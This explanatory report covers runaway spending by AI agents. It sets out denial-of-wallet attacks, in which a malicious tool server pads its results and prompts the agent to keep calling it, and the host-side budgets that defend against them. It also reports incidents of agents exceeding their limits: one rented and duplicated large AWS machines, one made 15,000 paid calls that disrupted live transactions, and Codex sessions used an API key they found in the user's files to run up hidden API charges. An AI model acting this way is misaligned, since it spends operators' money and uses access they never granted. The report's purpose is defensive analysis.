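Agents also keep tool results in the conversation, which mostly costs money. A language model keeps no state between calls, so the host sends it the whole conversation each time, including earlier tool results, and the provider charges for all of it again. Some providers store the conversation themselves, but earlier results can still count as input on every later call. A web page that an agent reads early in a long task can therefore cost many times what it cost on the first call.

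### Why the total grows with the square of the number of calls

Suppose an agent's first input is *P* tokens long, including its instructions, the tool definitions and the user's request. Each model call leads to a tool result of *T* tokens, which the host keeps. The first call then has *P* tokens of input, the second has *P* + *T*, the third has *P* + 2*T*, and the last of *N* calls has *P* + (*N* − 1) × *T*. Adding these up gives:

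total input = *N* × *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *T*

For 20 calls, an initial prompt of 2,000 tokens and results of 5,000 tokens each:

20 × 2,000 + 190 × 5,000 = 990,000 tokens

The initial prompt and the 19 results together contain only 97,000 tokens. The first result accounts for 95,000 of the billed tokens because the provider bills it on 19 calls. Doubling the number of calls to 40 would roughly quadruple the billed total, to 3,980,000 tokens. If the host dropped each result after the model had read it once, the provider would bill only 135,000 tokens for the 20 calls.

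The formula leaves out the model's own messages, which the host also keeps and the provider also bills again. It also leaves out the discount that many providers give on input they have processed recently. If repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the 20 calls would cost as much as 186,300 tokens at full price. Even with the discount, the cost of the repeated tokens grows with the square of the number of calls.

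A model's maximum input length limits the tokens in each call but is a much weaker limit on the total across calls. With a maximum of 200,000 tokens, the agent in the example could make 40 calls before it had to stop. If its results were 500 tokens long, it could make 397 calls and use about 40 million tokens in total.

### When an attacker controls a tool's results

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied how an attacker could exploit this billing. They assumed the attacker controls the results of a tool the operator has approved, such as a remote document search, but cannot change the host. The altered tool returns longer results than the task needs and prompts the agent to keep calling it. A list of allowed tools does not prevent this denial-of-wallet attack, because the tool is on the list.

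Checking the results against a schema does not prevent it either. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients check structured results against the tool's declared output schema, but the attackers' results can satisfy that schema. Zhang and colleagues write, "Schema conformity is not an economic bound". A schema could limit *T* by capping the length of a text field, but it could not limit the number of later calls that include the text, because that depends on what the host and the model do after the check.

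The researchers demonstrated the effect in eight short sessions in which an agent retrieved a three-page document. When the tool added 400 unnecessary tokens to its first result only, the input on the next three calls was 404, 407 and 404 tokens longer than in a normal session. When the tool padded every result, the excess grew from 404 to 812 and then 1,214. When the host removed the padding before the next call, the excess disappeared and the agent still completed the task. The researchers left two of the eight sessions out of these comparisons because their token counts had unexplained jumps.

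Their main experiment had 243 runs on models from six families, some with attacks and some without. For each run, they calculated an amplification factor by dividing the total input tokens by the input tokens of the first call. The highest was 14,293, in an attack on an agent that used Mistral Large.

That number is less alarming than it sounds, because the factor is also high for harmless agents. In the 20-call example, it is 990,000 ÷ 2,000 = 495. If the initial prompt were 200 tokens instead of 2,000, the factor would rise to 4,770, even though the total would be slightly lower. Ordinary runs in the experiment had factors of up to 209.

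The researchers had list prices to calculate dollar costs for 69 attack runs and nine ordinary ones. The most expensive attack run cost $3.40, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive ordinary run, and 51 of the 69 attack runs cost more than 10 cents. The ordinary runs used a different task, which may explain some of the gap. In a separate test where attacked and normal agents both made four tool calls, the most expensive attack raised the cost by only 25% with one provider and 31% with another, so most of the extra cost in the main experiment probably came from additional calls.

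Models varied widely in how long they kept going. With Llama 3.3, all nine runs of the simplest attack ended within two turns, while the median factor for the same attack on Mistral Large was over 4,000. But an operator could not safely rely on Llama to stop early, because in another version of the attack, one Llama run reached a factor of over 2,400, even though the typical run ended after a single call.

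*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a malicious tool server can raise average output tokens up to 658 times, from 87 to 57,255 for one model. The paper calls this an increase in "per-query cost", and *Bounded Autonomy* repeats that description, but the figure doesn't measure dollars or repeated input.

### Keeping, deleting or compressing the history

Removing old results from the conversation would stop them from being billed again, but the agent may still need them. Zhang and colleagues tested three policies on 12 small tasks, such as adding up numbers from three successive tool results. The host either kept every result in full, replaced earlier results with a short marker, or replaced them with brief summaries of their facts. It wrote these summaries using fixed rules, so they did not require another model call.

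The researchers ran each task in two versions with two providers, for 144 planned sessions. In one version, every new result repeated the earlier facts, so the agent could manage without the old results:

| Extra cost of keeping everything | Groq | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with deleting | 22.3% | 35.9% |
| Compared with compressing | 21.2% | 30.0% |

In the other version, each result contained a fact that appeared nowhere else. Agents that kept every result completed at least 10 of the 12 tasks with each provider. Agents that compressed results completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other, but agents that deleted results completed only two with each.

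Compression looks like the better policy here, since it saved nearly as much as deletion and rarely made a task fail. But the tasks had only three tool steps, and keeping everything added only about a hundredth of a cent to a typical session. By the formula above, the savings should be much larger in long sessions, but compression may be harder there. The researchers' host could pick out the necessary facts with fixed rules, whereas an agent reading legal documents may not know until much later which clause it needs.

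Microsoft uses another approach in TokenOps, its open-source system for controlling the cost of agent runs. When a tool returns an oversized result, the host stores it and gives the model a short reference to it. The provider charges for the full text only if the agent retrieves it. This works well when the agent needs one paragraph of a large file, but saves little if it needs the whole file.

### Safeguards in public tool servers

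Zhang and colleagues searched 3,830 public repositories of MCP servers and related connection software for safeguards. The search covered only some of the files in each repository and confirmed safeguards in 1.9% of the repositories. They then chose 100 repositories at random, fully audited the 95 that were still public, and found safeguards in 17 (17.9%). The partial search had missed 16 of those 17, so its figure was far too low.

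| Safeguard in the code | Repositories out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Limit on the size of the input | 5 |
| Limit on the rate of requests | 7 |
| Limit on repeated steps | 9 |
| Limit on spending | 1 |
| At least one of these | 17 |
| All four | 0 |

The audit probably understates how well protected agents are. It examined only source code, so it would have missed a rate limit that an operator sets when installing a server. More importantly, a tool server does not control how often the host sends its results back to the model. The maintainers of MCP's Python SDK closed the researchers' report of the problem, saying that the host application was responsible for limiting this. Their position is reasonable because only the host can track the length of the conversation and how much the user is willing to spend. The audit shows that operators shouldn't expect tool servers to protect them, but it didn't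 measure how many hosts have their own limits.

### Four limits in the host

Zhang and colleagues built four limits into the host, which applies them before the next model call. They tested strict, moderate and relaxed settings. These are the moderate ones:

| What the host limits | Moderate setting |
|---|---|
| Size of the input | 20,000 tokens per call and 50,000 per session |
| Growth of the input since the previous call | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first input (growth of up to 2,000 tokens is always allowed) |
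| Use of tools | 5 turns in a row, 3 calls per turn and 15 calls in total |
| Spending | 10 cents per session |

When the researchers replayed records of 41 attacks, the limits stopped every attack at all three settings, and the growth limit usually acted first. A replay cannot show how an attacker would adapt, so the researchers also constructed seven records to test the limits separately, most of them with growth too slow to trigger the growth limit. The host stopped all seven. The most expensive reached 10.5 cents, slightly over the spending limit, because the host adds a call's cost only after the call finishes. In live tests, the host stopped 23 of 25 attacks, and the provider's limit on request size blocked the other two.

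The limits can also stop legitimate work. In the 20-call example, the fifth call has 22,000 tokens of input, so the moderate setting would end the session there, even though the agent is only reading documents. The growth limit was the least disruptive in the tests, affecting two of 1,050 ordinary runs. The limit on tool use interrupted all 60 test workflows of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth turn. The researchers changed this limit to restrict long chains of tool calls only when the retained history is also growing too much. The new version interrupted none of the 60 workflows, but the researchers had used those workflows to design it. The unchanged spending limit still stopped seven of them.

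Another test compared two spending rules on 24 workflows with ten milestones each. Under the first, the host stopped the agent at 10 cents. Under the second, the host raised the limit to 13 and then 16 cents as it confirmed that the agent had reached certain milestones.

| | Fixed 10 cents | Up to 16 cents with progress |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows completed | 13 | 22 |
| Stopped by the spending limit | 9 | 0 |
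| Average cost per workflow | 9.9 cents | 11.3 cents |
| Total cost per completed workflow | 18.3 cents | 12.3 cents |

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove that checking progress helps, because the second rule also allowed more spending. A flat limit of 16 cents might have worked just as well. But the comparison shows how wasteful a slightly low limit can be. The fixed limit stopped nine workflows after their ninth milestone, when the operator had already paid for nearly all the work.

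### Reserving tokens before each call

A host that counts spending only after each call can exceed its limit by the cost of one call. *Bounded Autonomy* avoids this by reserving the maximum in advance. All model and tool calls pass through a gateway, a part of the host that keeps the accounts. A model call has four stages:

1. The gateway counts the tokens in the request, adds the longest answer the model may give, and reserves that amount from the budget. If too little is left, it does not send the request.
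2. It records the call and sends the request to the model.
3. When the call finishes, it deducts the tokens actually used and returns the rest of the reservation to the budget.
4. It checks the result before passing it on to the agent.

For example, if the request has 22,000 tokens and the answer can have up to 16,000, the gateway reserves 38,000. If the model writes only 500 tokens, the gateway deducts 22,500 and returns 15,500. Ethereum's prepaid gas works similarly.

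Reservations also prevent simultaneous calls from using the same part of the budget. Suppose 50,000 tokens are left and two agents each try to make the call above. If the host only checked that each call would fit, it would approve both, and together they could use 76,000 tokens. With reservations, only 12,000 tokens remain after the first call starts, so the gateway refuses the second.

If no call can use more than its reservation, the total can never exceed the budget. To guarantee this, the gateway must always leave room for the longest possible answer. With 30,000 tokens left, it would refuse the same call even if the answer would have been one sentence.

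The budget also covers retries. The host divides a task into subtasks in advance and gives each one a token budget, based mainly on the upper end of what subtasks used in ordinary runs. It grants this budget only once, so an agent cannot get more by restarting. Failed subtasks share one recovery pool, which stays the same size no matter how many fail. In the experiments, the pool held 10% of the task's total budget and allowed at most three attempts.

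### Protection and lost work

*Bounded Autonomy* tested an agent with token budgets and a recovery pool against one that had the same plan of subtasks but neither of these limits. The 127 test tasks came from a public benchmark and were mostly customer service tasks for airlines, shops, banks and telephone companies. Without an attack, the limits did not lower the completion rate. Both agents completed 76% of the tasks with the model Qwen3.8-Flash. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the agent with limits completed 86% and the one without completed 83%. Average token use differed by less than 2% with either model.

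The researchers then simulated three kinds of attack at increasing intensity. These are the results for Qwen at the highest intensity:

| Attack | Tokens without limits | Tokens with limits | Reduction | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra text added up to four times | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | −14 points |
| One oversized tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | −3 points |
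| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | +5 points |

The first attack is the closest to the repeated billing that Zhang and colleagues studied. Against it, the protection saved less than a quarter of the tokens, and the success rate fell from 57% to 43%. At lower intensities, the limited agent did about as well as the one without limits, or slightly better. The results for DeepSeek were similar, with a saving of about 74% on the oversized result and lower success rates under the most intense versions of the other two attacks.

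Switching off the recovery pool reduced average success under the three attacks from 58% to 21%, from 64% to 23% and from 55% to 31%. The limits alone would therefore have ended most attacked tasks before completion. Agents used less than 40% of the pool on average, so a smaller one might have been enough for most runs.

### What the guarantee depends on

The token guarantee in *Bounded Autonomy* holds only if nobody has compromised the host or the gateway and the agent cannot reach the model without going through the gateway. The platform therefore keeps the model's access credentials away from the agent. The provider also has to enforce the maximum answer length and report token use correctly. If a call exceeds its reservation, the gateway ends the run but cannot recover the tokens.

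The host's independent check on progress also needs a reliable record, such as an order in the shop's database. The check suits companies whose own software records every transaction, but it would be difficult to use for open-ended research, where no database records whether a report is good.

Token budgets do not limit the resources that tool actions use directly. A database query uses no model tokens while it runs, so the gateway has separate limits. In the experiments, these were 400 tool calls per run, 120 seconds per tool call and 35 minutes for the whole run. Neither these limits nor the token budget would cap the rent on a server.

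Side effects complicate retries too. Before the host retries an interrupted action, it checks whether the action took effect, and if it cannot tell, it does not repeat the action. This prevents many duplicate orders and payments. The guarantee explicitly excludes side effects that the host cannot observe, such as a message an agent sends through an outside service that keeps no record the host can read.

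### Budgets shared by several agents

Many systems divide a task among several agents, so the budget has to be divided too. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) begins with a press report of two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The paper proposes giving each agent a contract that limits several resources, such as tokens, calls to outside services, running time and dollars, and ends when the agent uses up any one of them. An agent can delegate parts of its budget to others, but the parts may not add up to more than it has. If an agent with 100,000 tokens gives 40,000 to each of two helpers, it has 20,000 left for itself and any further helpers.

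Unlike the gateway in *Bounded Autonomy*, Ye and Tan's system counts tokens after each model call. They acknowledge that it can't stop a single expensive call, only the calls that follow. In one test, it halted an agent with a 40,000-token budget after the agent had used 56,000.

They also ran a pair of agents on 70 programming problems, one writing code and the other reviewing it. With contracts, average use fell by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The success rate was 52.9% with contracts and 60.0% without. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 70 problems a real loss of several percentage points could easily go undetected. Much of the saving came from preventing a few extremely long runs, so an operator whose agents rarely get stuck should expect to save less. The agents with contracts were also limited to three rounds of revision instead of six and were told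 how much budget remained, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the token limit.

Agents that share a budget need a shared record of spending. Microsoft describes a bug in an early version of TokenOps, which it tested with a research agent and a summarizing agent in separate processes. Each process counted its own spending from zero, so a $2 limit for the whole run allowed each agent to spend $2. The system passed all its tests because each agent stayed within $2 by its own count. The developers fixed the bug by moving the count into one ledger that both agents read and update. Before each call, the system can also check whether the call's maximum cost fits within the remaining budget.

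Microsoft reports that in 27 trials, TokenOps reduced the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the share of runs that finished within the spending cap rose from 67% to 96%. That rise is weak evidence about the quality of the work, because enforcing a cap keeps more runs under it. Microsoft also notes that TokenOps cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

*Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 confirmed incidents in which agents overran their budgets and 28 design gaps that the maintainers of agent software acknowledged. It also presents a budget for programs written in Rust, whose compiler can track the ownership of each value. A program that tries to copy a budget, spend it twice or use it after handing it to another agent will not compile. This could prevent double counting within one program, but it would not by itself have prevented Microsoft's bug, because a compiler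 cannot check two separately running processes against each other. Also, most agent software is written in Python, which has no comparable check.

### Cost rules in agent policy languages

Some developers use a policy language to write rules about what an agent may do, and a program enforces those rules. Cost limits might seem to belong among them. Two well-known policy languages, Progent and AgentSpec, differ in whether a rule can depend on past actions.

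*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for writing rules about tool calls, designed to stop outsiders from misleading agents into harmful ones. Each rule allows or forbids a tool depending on its arguments. A rule can compare numbers, check a list's length or match text against a regular expression, so it could limit a search to 100 results per call. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. On a standard test of such attacks, it reduced the attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%.

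Progent's rules cannot express a cumulative limit, however, because they cannot refer to earlier calls, token counts or money spent. They are JSON schemas, like the argument schemas many tools already have, and Progent checks each call separately. If a rule allows a call that reads 20 emails, the agent can make that call a thousand times.

The language does let a model update the policy during a task, but updates that allow new calls need approval. Shi and colleagues prove that the set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink between approvals. This does not limit how often a model can repeat an allowed call, because repetition does not enlarge the set. A separate program could count the calls and replace the policy with one that forbids everything once the budget runs out, but that program would then be enforcing the limit, and Progent would only block the calls. People can also make mistakes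 when they choose limits for individual arguments. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which reviews Progent among other defences, warns that writing Progent policies by hand is error-prone.

AgentSpec is more flexible. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, define a rule as an event, a condition and a response. For example, before an agent transfers money, a rule can check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. The conditions are ordinary Python functions that can examine the user's request and everything the agent has done so far in the task. A developer could therefore write a function that adds up the tokens used and build a rule around it:

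```
rule @limit_tokens
trigger state_change
check over_token_budget
enforce stop
end
```

AgentSpec has no built-in function like `over_token_budget`, so the developer would have to write one and give it access to token counts. AgentSpec can check rules before an action runs, but by then the provider has already billed the model call that chose the action. A check after a tool returns its result can stop the agent before the next model call. One of AgentSpec's standard responses to a rule violation prompts the model to revise its plan, which would use more tokens when the budget had already run out.

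Even then, the rule would count only past use, so one large call could still exceed the budget, as in *Agent Contracts*. To prevent this, the function would have to estimate the most tokens the next call could use. If several agents shared the budget, it would also need a shared ledger where tokens could be reserved. AgentSpec could then enforce the limit, but the developer would have built most of the accounting system separately.

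## Cloud accounts: permitted requests that ran up large bills

A token budget does not limit the cloud resources an agent can rent. In May 2026, an agent with access to an account at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service, ran up a reported bill of $6,531.30 in about a day. The agent's requests passed AWS's permission checks, and its operator learned of the cost from a credit card charge.

### A scan of a hobby network

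*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes the agent's attempt to join DN42, a private network where hobbyists practise the routing methods that internet providers use. The agent arrived on 9 May and asked an administrator to register it, because its instructions prevented it from writing code in git repositories, where DN42 keeps its registry. It said its user wanted an index of the network and had given it an AWS key that would expire the following week. The volunteers told it to read the registration guide and ask its owner for permission. Scans of DN42 are fairly common and many members do not object to them, but under the network's policies people are expected to announce a scan, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable speed.

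The owner gave permission, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), an AI-assisted blog post that quotes Lan Tian's account. Later that day the agent proposed to scan a whole block of private internet addresses every hour at 100 gigabits a second, while members' servers typically had connections of 0.1 to 1 gigabit. The agent also rented the machines for the scan and told the volunteers that the machines were "consuming credits with each passing hour".

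No set of machines could have finished this scan. The block contains 2¹²⁰ addresses, or about 10³⁶. One DN42 member estimated that scanning just 2⁶⁴ of them would take about a thousand years at the proposed speed, and the full block is 72 quadrillion times larger.

InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports that the agent rented five machines with 48 processors each, along with load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, and other services. The agent ordered them with a template, a file listing the resources AWS should create. It then applied the template repeatedly and duplicated the whole set. Community members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job, presumably by scanning only the addresses in use. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

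### Oversized machines and repeated deployments

The operator had given the agent a key with unrestricted rights to create resources. The key was valid, so AWS accepted the first deployment and the repeats. DN42 had not agreed to the scan, but AWS does not check whether third parties consent to what its customers' machines do. The agent's instructions placed restrictions on writing to a repository, which is free, but evidently none on renting machines.

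The agent made two separate mistakes: it chose machines that were far too large, and it deployed them more than once. The first mistake alone cannot explain the bill. If five machines had cost $6,531.30 in 24 hours, the price of each would have been:

$6,531.30 ÷ (5 × 24 hours) ≈ $54 an hour

That is over a dollar an hour for each processor, whereas ordinary cloud processors rent for a few cents. If each processor cost 5 cents an hour, the five machines would cost 12 dollars an hour, or 288 dollars a day. The rest of the bill must have come from the duplicates, the other services and outgoing data, which AWS also charges for. One DN42 member mentioned "30 aws servers", which would mean six copies of the set, but this may have been a guess. At the same price, 30 machines would cost 1,728 dollars a day, about a quarter of the bill.

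DN42's members added to the cost on purpose. The blog post quotes Lan Tian as saying the members reached a "silent consensus" to waste the agent's tokens and AWS resources, and Lan Tian also discusses wasting outgoing traffic. The bill therefore resulted partly from an accident and partly from something close to a denial-of-wallet attack. InfoQ gives only the total, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

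The evidence for the amount is also fairly weak. The $6,531.30 figure appears in an email asking DN42's members for donations to cover the bill. One member had suspected a scam on the first day, and the blog post's writer had not verified the bill. The agent's public requests are better documented because the volunteers saw and answered them.

### An accounting agent and a corrupted value

An unnamed financial company ran up a larger bill faster. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, describes the case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report that draws on its own field work. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the report for a security news site, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells the case in more detail.

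A company used an agent to investigate discrepancies in its accounts, and let it read and change internal billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it called to format the record failed. With no attacker involved, the agent kept trying to correct the problem, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour at a cost of about $50,000. It also disrupted live business transactions.

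These figures imply an average of about $3.33 per call, four calls a second and at least $833 a minute. The price per call is high, and Churchill does not say which service charged it. Churchill recommends that the host check a limit before every paid call. A limit of 200 calls, for example, would have held the cost to about $670 at the average price. A limit on the cost of each call would not have been enough, for the same reason that a limit on each download did not protect a disk.

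Churchill also argues that an agent should stop and ask for help when a tool fails in a way the agent cannot resolve. This would probably have prevented the incident, but an agent that stops at every error would be of little use, so most developers will want to allow a few retries. Churchill's claim that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the problem is less convincing, because testers could have given the agent damaged records, a common way to test accounting software.

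Without write access, the agent could only have proposed corrections for a person to apply. Its repeated attempts would have left the live transactions unchanged, but the company would still have had to pay for the calls.

### A subscription limit and a second meter

A limit on one kind of spending may not apply to another. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user describes splitting a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in July 2026. The sessions ran on a ChatGPT subscription, which has a usage limit. One of them wrote scripts that sent the work to OpenAI's API, which OpenAI bills separately by the token. The scripts used an API key they found in the settings file of the user's own application, which was in the working folder. In one day they made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens,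 which cost about $453.

The user had told the sessions not to use the ChatGPT website but had not thought to forbid the API. Codex's request log did not show the calls because the scripts ran as separate programs. The scripts could also send work to Google's Gemini. The user reports charges there too but cannot separate them from charges for the application's normal use.

According to the user, Codex wrote the scripts because it had reached the subscription limit. The quoted excerpts leave some doubt about this, because they come from a 4,439-line record with code from the first script at the beginning and the notice about the limit at the end. If the record is chronological, the session was already preparing to use the paid interface before the notice appeared. In either case, the subscription limit did not count spending on the paid interface, so it could not restrict that spending.

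The API account had its own monthly limit of $600, but the bill for July was $812.47. The user concluded that the limit worked as an alert and did not stop requests. OpenAI's support staff confirmed only that scripts using such a key incur API charges. This is one person's report, though it includes an unusual amount of detail from billing records.

Keeping the key out of the folder would have prevented these charges. If an agent needs a key, the operator can give it a separate one with its own budget, but this limits charges reliably only if the service provider enforces the budget as a hard limit.

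### Why billing alerts come late

Cloud companies bill for many small amounts, such as each second a machine runs, and it takes time to collect and price them. AWS updates the billing data behind its budget tool at least once a day. AWS refreshes the budgets themselves up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart. InfoQ reports that cost data can lag by up to 24 hours. An agent can keep spending throughout that time:

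overspending = spending rate × (billing delay + time to react)

The DN42 bill averaged $272 an hour. At that rate, an alert delayed by eight hours arrives after almost $2,200 in charges, and one delayed by 24 hours arrives after the whole bill has accrued. The accounting agent spent $50,000 in less than an hour, so an alert based on the same kind of data would have arrived too late to limit the spending.

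The delay is partly a design choice. Snowflake's *Cost management* (2025) announced that customers of this cloud data company could have their budgets updated hourly if they paid more for computing. Hourly updates would have helped the DN42 operator a great deal, but not the financial company.

AWS can also automatically apply a policy that stops an account from creating more resources once it goes over budget. This would have ended the duplication on DN42, but the machines the agent had already rented would have kept running. According to AWS, when one of its spend limits takes effect, new machines may not launch, but those already running also stay on. AWS also pauses idle resources about five days before a customer would reach the limit, which doesn't help when the whole bill builds up in one day.

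AWS's *Understanding unexpected charges* advises customers with machines still running to identify the resources behind a charge before terminating them. Repeated deployments leave more resources to find.

If an operator writes a program to shut everything down when the bill looks too high, a billing error could trigger it, and it would act faster than a person. N2WS's *AWS's Billing Bug* describes an error in AWS's cost estimates that led customers to pause services and delete resources, although nothing in AWS's infrastructure had failed.

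### Alerts on events and quotas

AWS records a request to start a machine within minutes, long before the cost appears in the billing data. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, therefore recommends setting alerts for launches of large machines. If the DN42 operator had received such an alert and shut everything down 15 minutes after the launch, the cost would have been about $68 at the average rate. But an alert limits the cost only if a person or automated software responds to it, and the operator, who took a day to notice the problem, might have slept through one.

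Event alerts work less well in the accounting case. Paid calls look much alike, so an alert would have to depend on how many the agent made in a short time. Even if someone had stopped the agent within five minutes, it would have spent over $4,000.

A quota limits how much an account can rent at once, so it works even when nobody is monitoring the account. AWS sets its main quotas for rented machines by number of processors. A quota of 240 processors would have allowed the DN42 agent's first set of five machines and blocked the second. It would have limited the hourly rent for machines, but not the number of hours or the charges for traffic.

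The quota must also stay where the operator set it. FivexL's *AWS News You Can Actually Use In 2026* reports that AWS can now request a higher quota automatically when a customer nears the current one. This prevents outages when a website becomes popular, but an agent that keeps deploying the same template can also trigger an increase. Operators should leave this feature off for an agent's account.

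### A ban on large machines

An operator can also forbid an account to rent certain types of machine. Schmidt's claim that "an agent that can only launch small instances caps its own damage" is true of the damage from each instance (a rented machine), but the agent can rent more of them.

Suppose each processor costs 5 cents an hour. A large machine with 48 processors then costs $2.40 an hour, and a small one with two processors costs 10 cents. The operator bans the large type:

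| The agent's request | Under the ban | Cost per hour if it runs | Cost over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 large machines | blocked | $12.00 | $8,640 |
| 5 small machines | allowed | $0.50 | $360 |
| 5 small machines, deployed 24 times | allowed | $12.00 | $8,640 |
| 120 small machines in one request | allowed | $12.00 | $8,640 |

The ban makes an accidental repeat much cheaper, since each extra set adds 50 cents an hour instead of 12 dollars. But the total cost has no upper bound, because the number of machines isn't limited. An agent whose request is blocked might even ask for 120 small machines instead, which have as many processors as the five large ones.

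A bound on the rent needs a limit on each part of the calculation:

maximum rent = machines at once × highest hourly price × hours

A quota of ten small machines caps the rent at a dollar an hour. If the operator also shuts down every machine after 24 hours and blocks new rentals, the total rent cannot exceed 24 dollars. Load balancers, outgoing data and calls to language models need separate limits.

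These rules can get in the way of other work. A company may need large machines for its main database, so InfoQ recommends giving each agent a separate account. Some agents also have good reasons to rent a large machine for an hour, and a person could approve those requests individually.

### Previews and duplicate-request protection

A preview lists the resources a template would create before AWS creates them. For the DN42 template, it would have shown five large machines, and a validator could have multiplied their number by the hourly price and rejected the template based on the total. This is much easier than predicting how much work a database query will take, because the hourly price of a machine is fixed. But the preview doesn't show how long the machines will run or how much data they will send, so the validator can calculate an hourly rate but not the final bill. The validator would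 also treat the sixth copy of a template the same as the first, unless it included what the account is already renting.

A standard way to prevent accidental repeats is to attach a unique identifier, called an idempotency key, to a request. The server stores the key with the result. If the connection fails and the program sends the request again with the same key, the server returns the first result without creating anything new. AWS accepts such keys for renting machines and deploying templates.

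The protection works only if the repeat uses the same key. AWS also does not allow two sets of resources with the same name in one region, so the DN42 agent presumably used a new name or region for each copy. A model that can generate a new name can also generate a new key, and AWS would then treat the repeat as a new request.

The host should therefore create the key. It could calculate one from the template's text, but changing a single character would produce a different key. A key based on the task is stricter because it allows only one deployment per task, however the agent rewrites the template. A user who wants separate copies for testing and for customers would have to authorise the second.

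On DN42, this would have prevented the duplicates but left the first five machines running. It would probably have helped less with the accounting agent. If the agent was trying a different correction each time, its calls were not duplicates, and only a limit on their total number or cost would have stopped them.

### How common such bills are

These incidents don't show how often agents run up large bills. Working that out would require counting the agents that have access to cloud accounts and all those that overspent, including unreported cases where an agent wasted only 40 dollars. Jamison (2026), in *AWS Bill Shock Preventer*, calls surprise bills one of the most common problems for startups, but gives no numbers and includes ordinary causes such as forgotten machines. The 63 confirmed incidents in *Token Budgets* are only a minimum count.

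Counting news stories would be misleading too. The articles by Pogorelec and Churchill both describe the one case from Mandiant's report. InfoQ discusses the DN42 bill alongside a small agency's $14,000 charge, but that charge came from thieves who used the agency's stolen access keys to run language models, not from requests made by the agency's own software.

Companies have little reason to publish their mistakes, and people are more likely to share a story if the bill is large or the agent's behaviour is funny. Successful limits get even less attention, because when a quota stops an agent from starting a second set of machines, the only trace may be an error message in a log. Published incidents are therefore also poor evidence of how often limits work.
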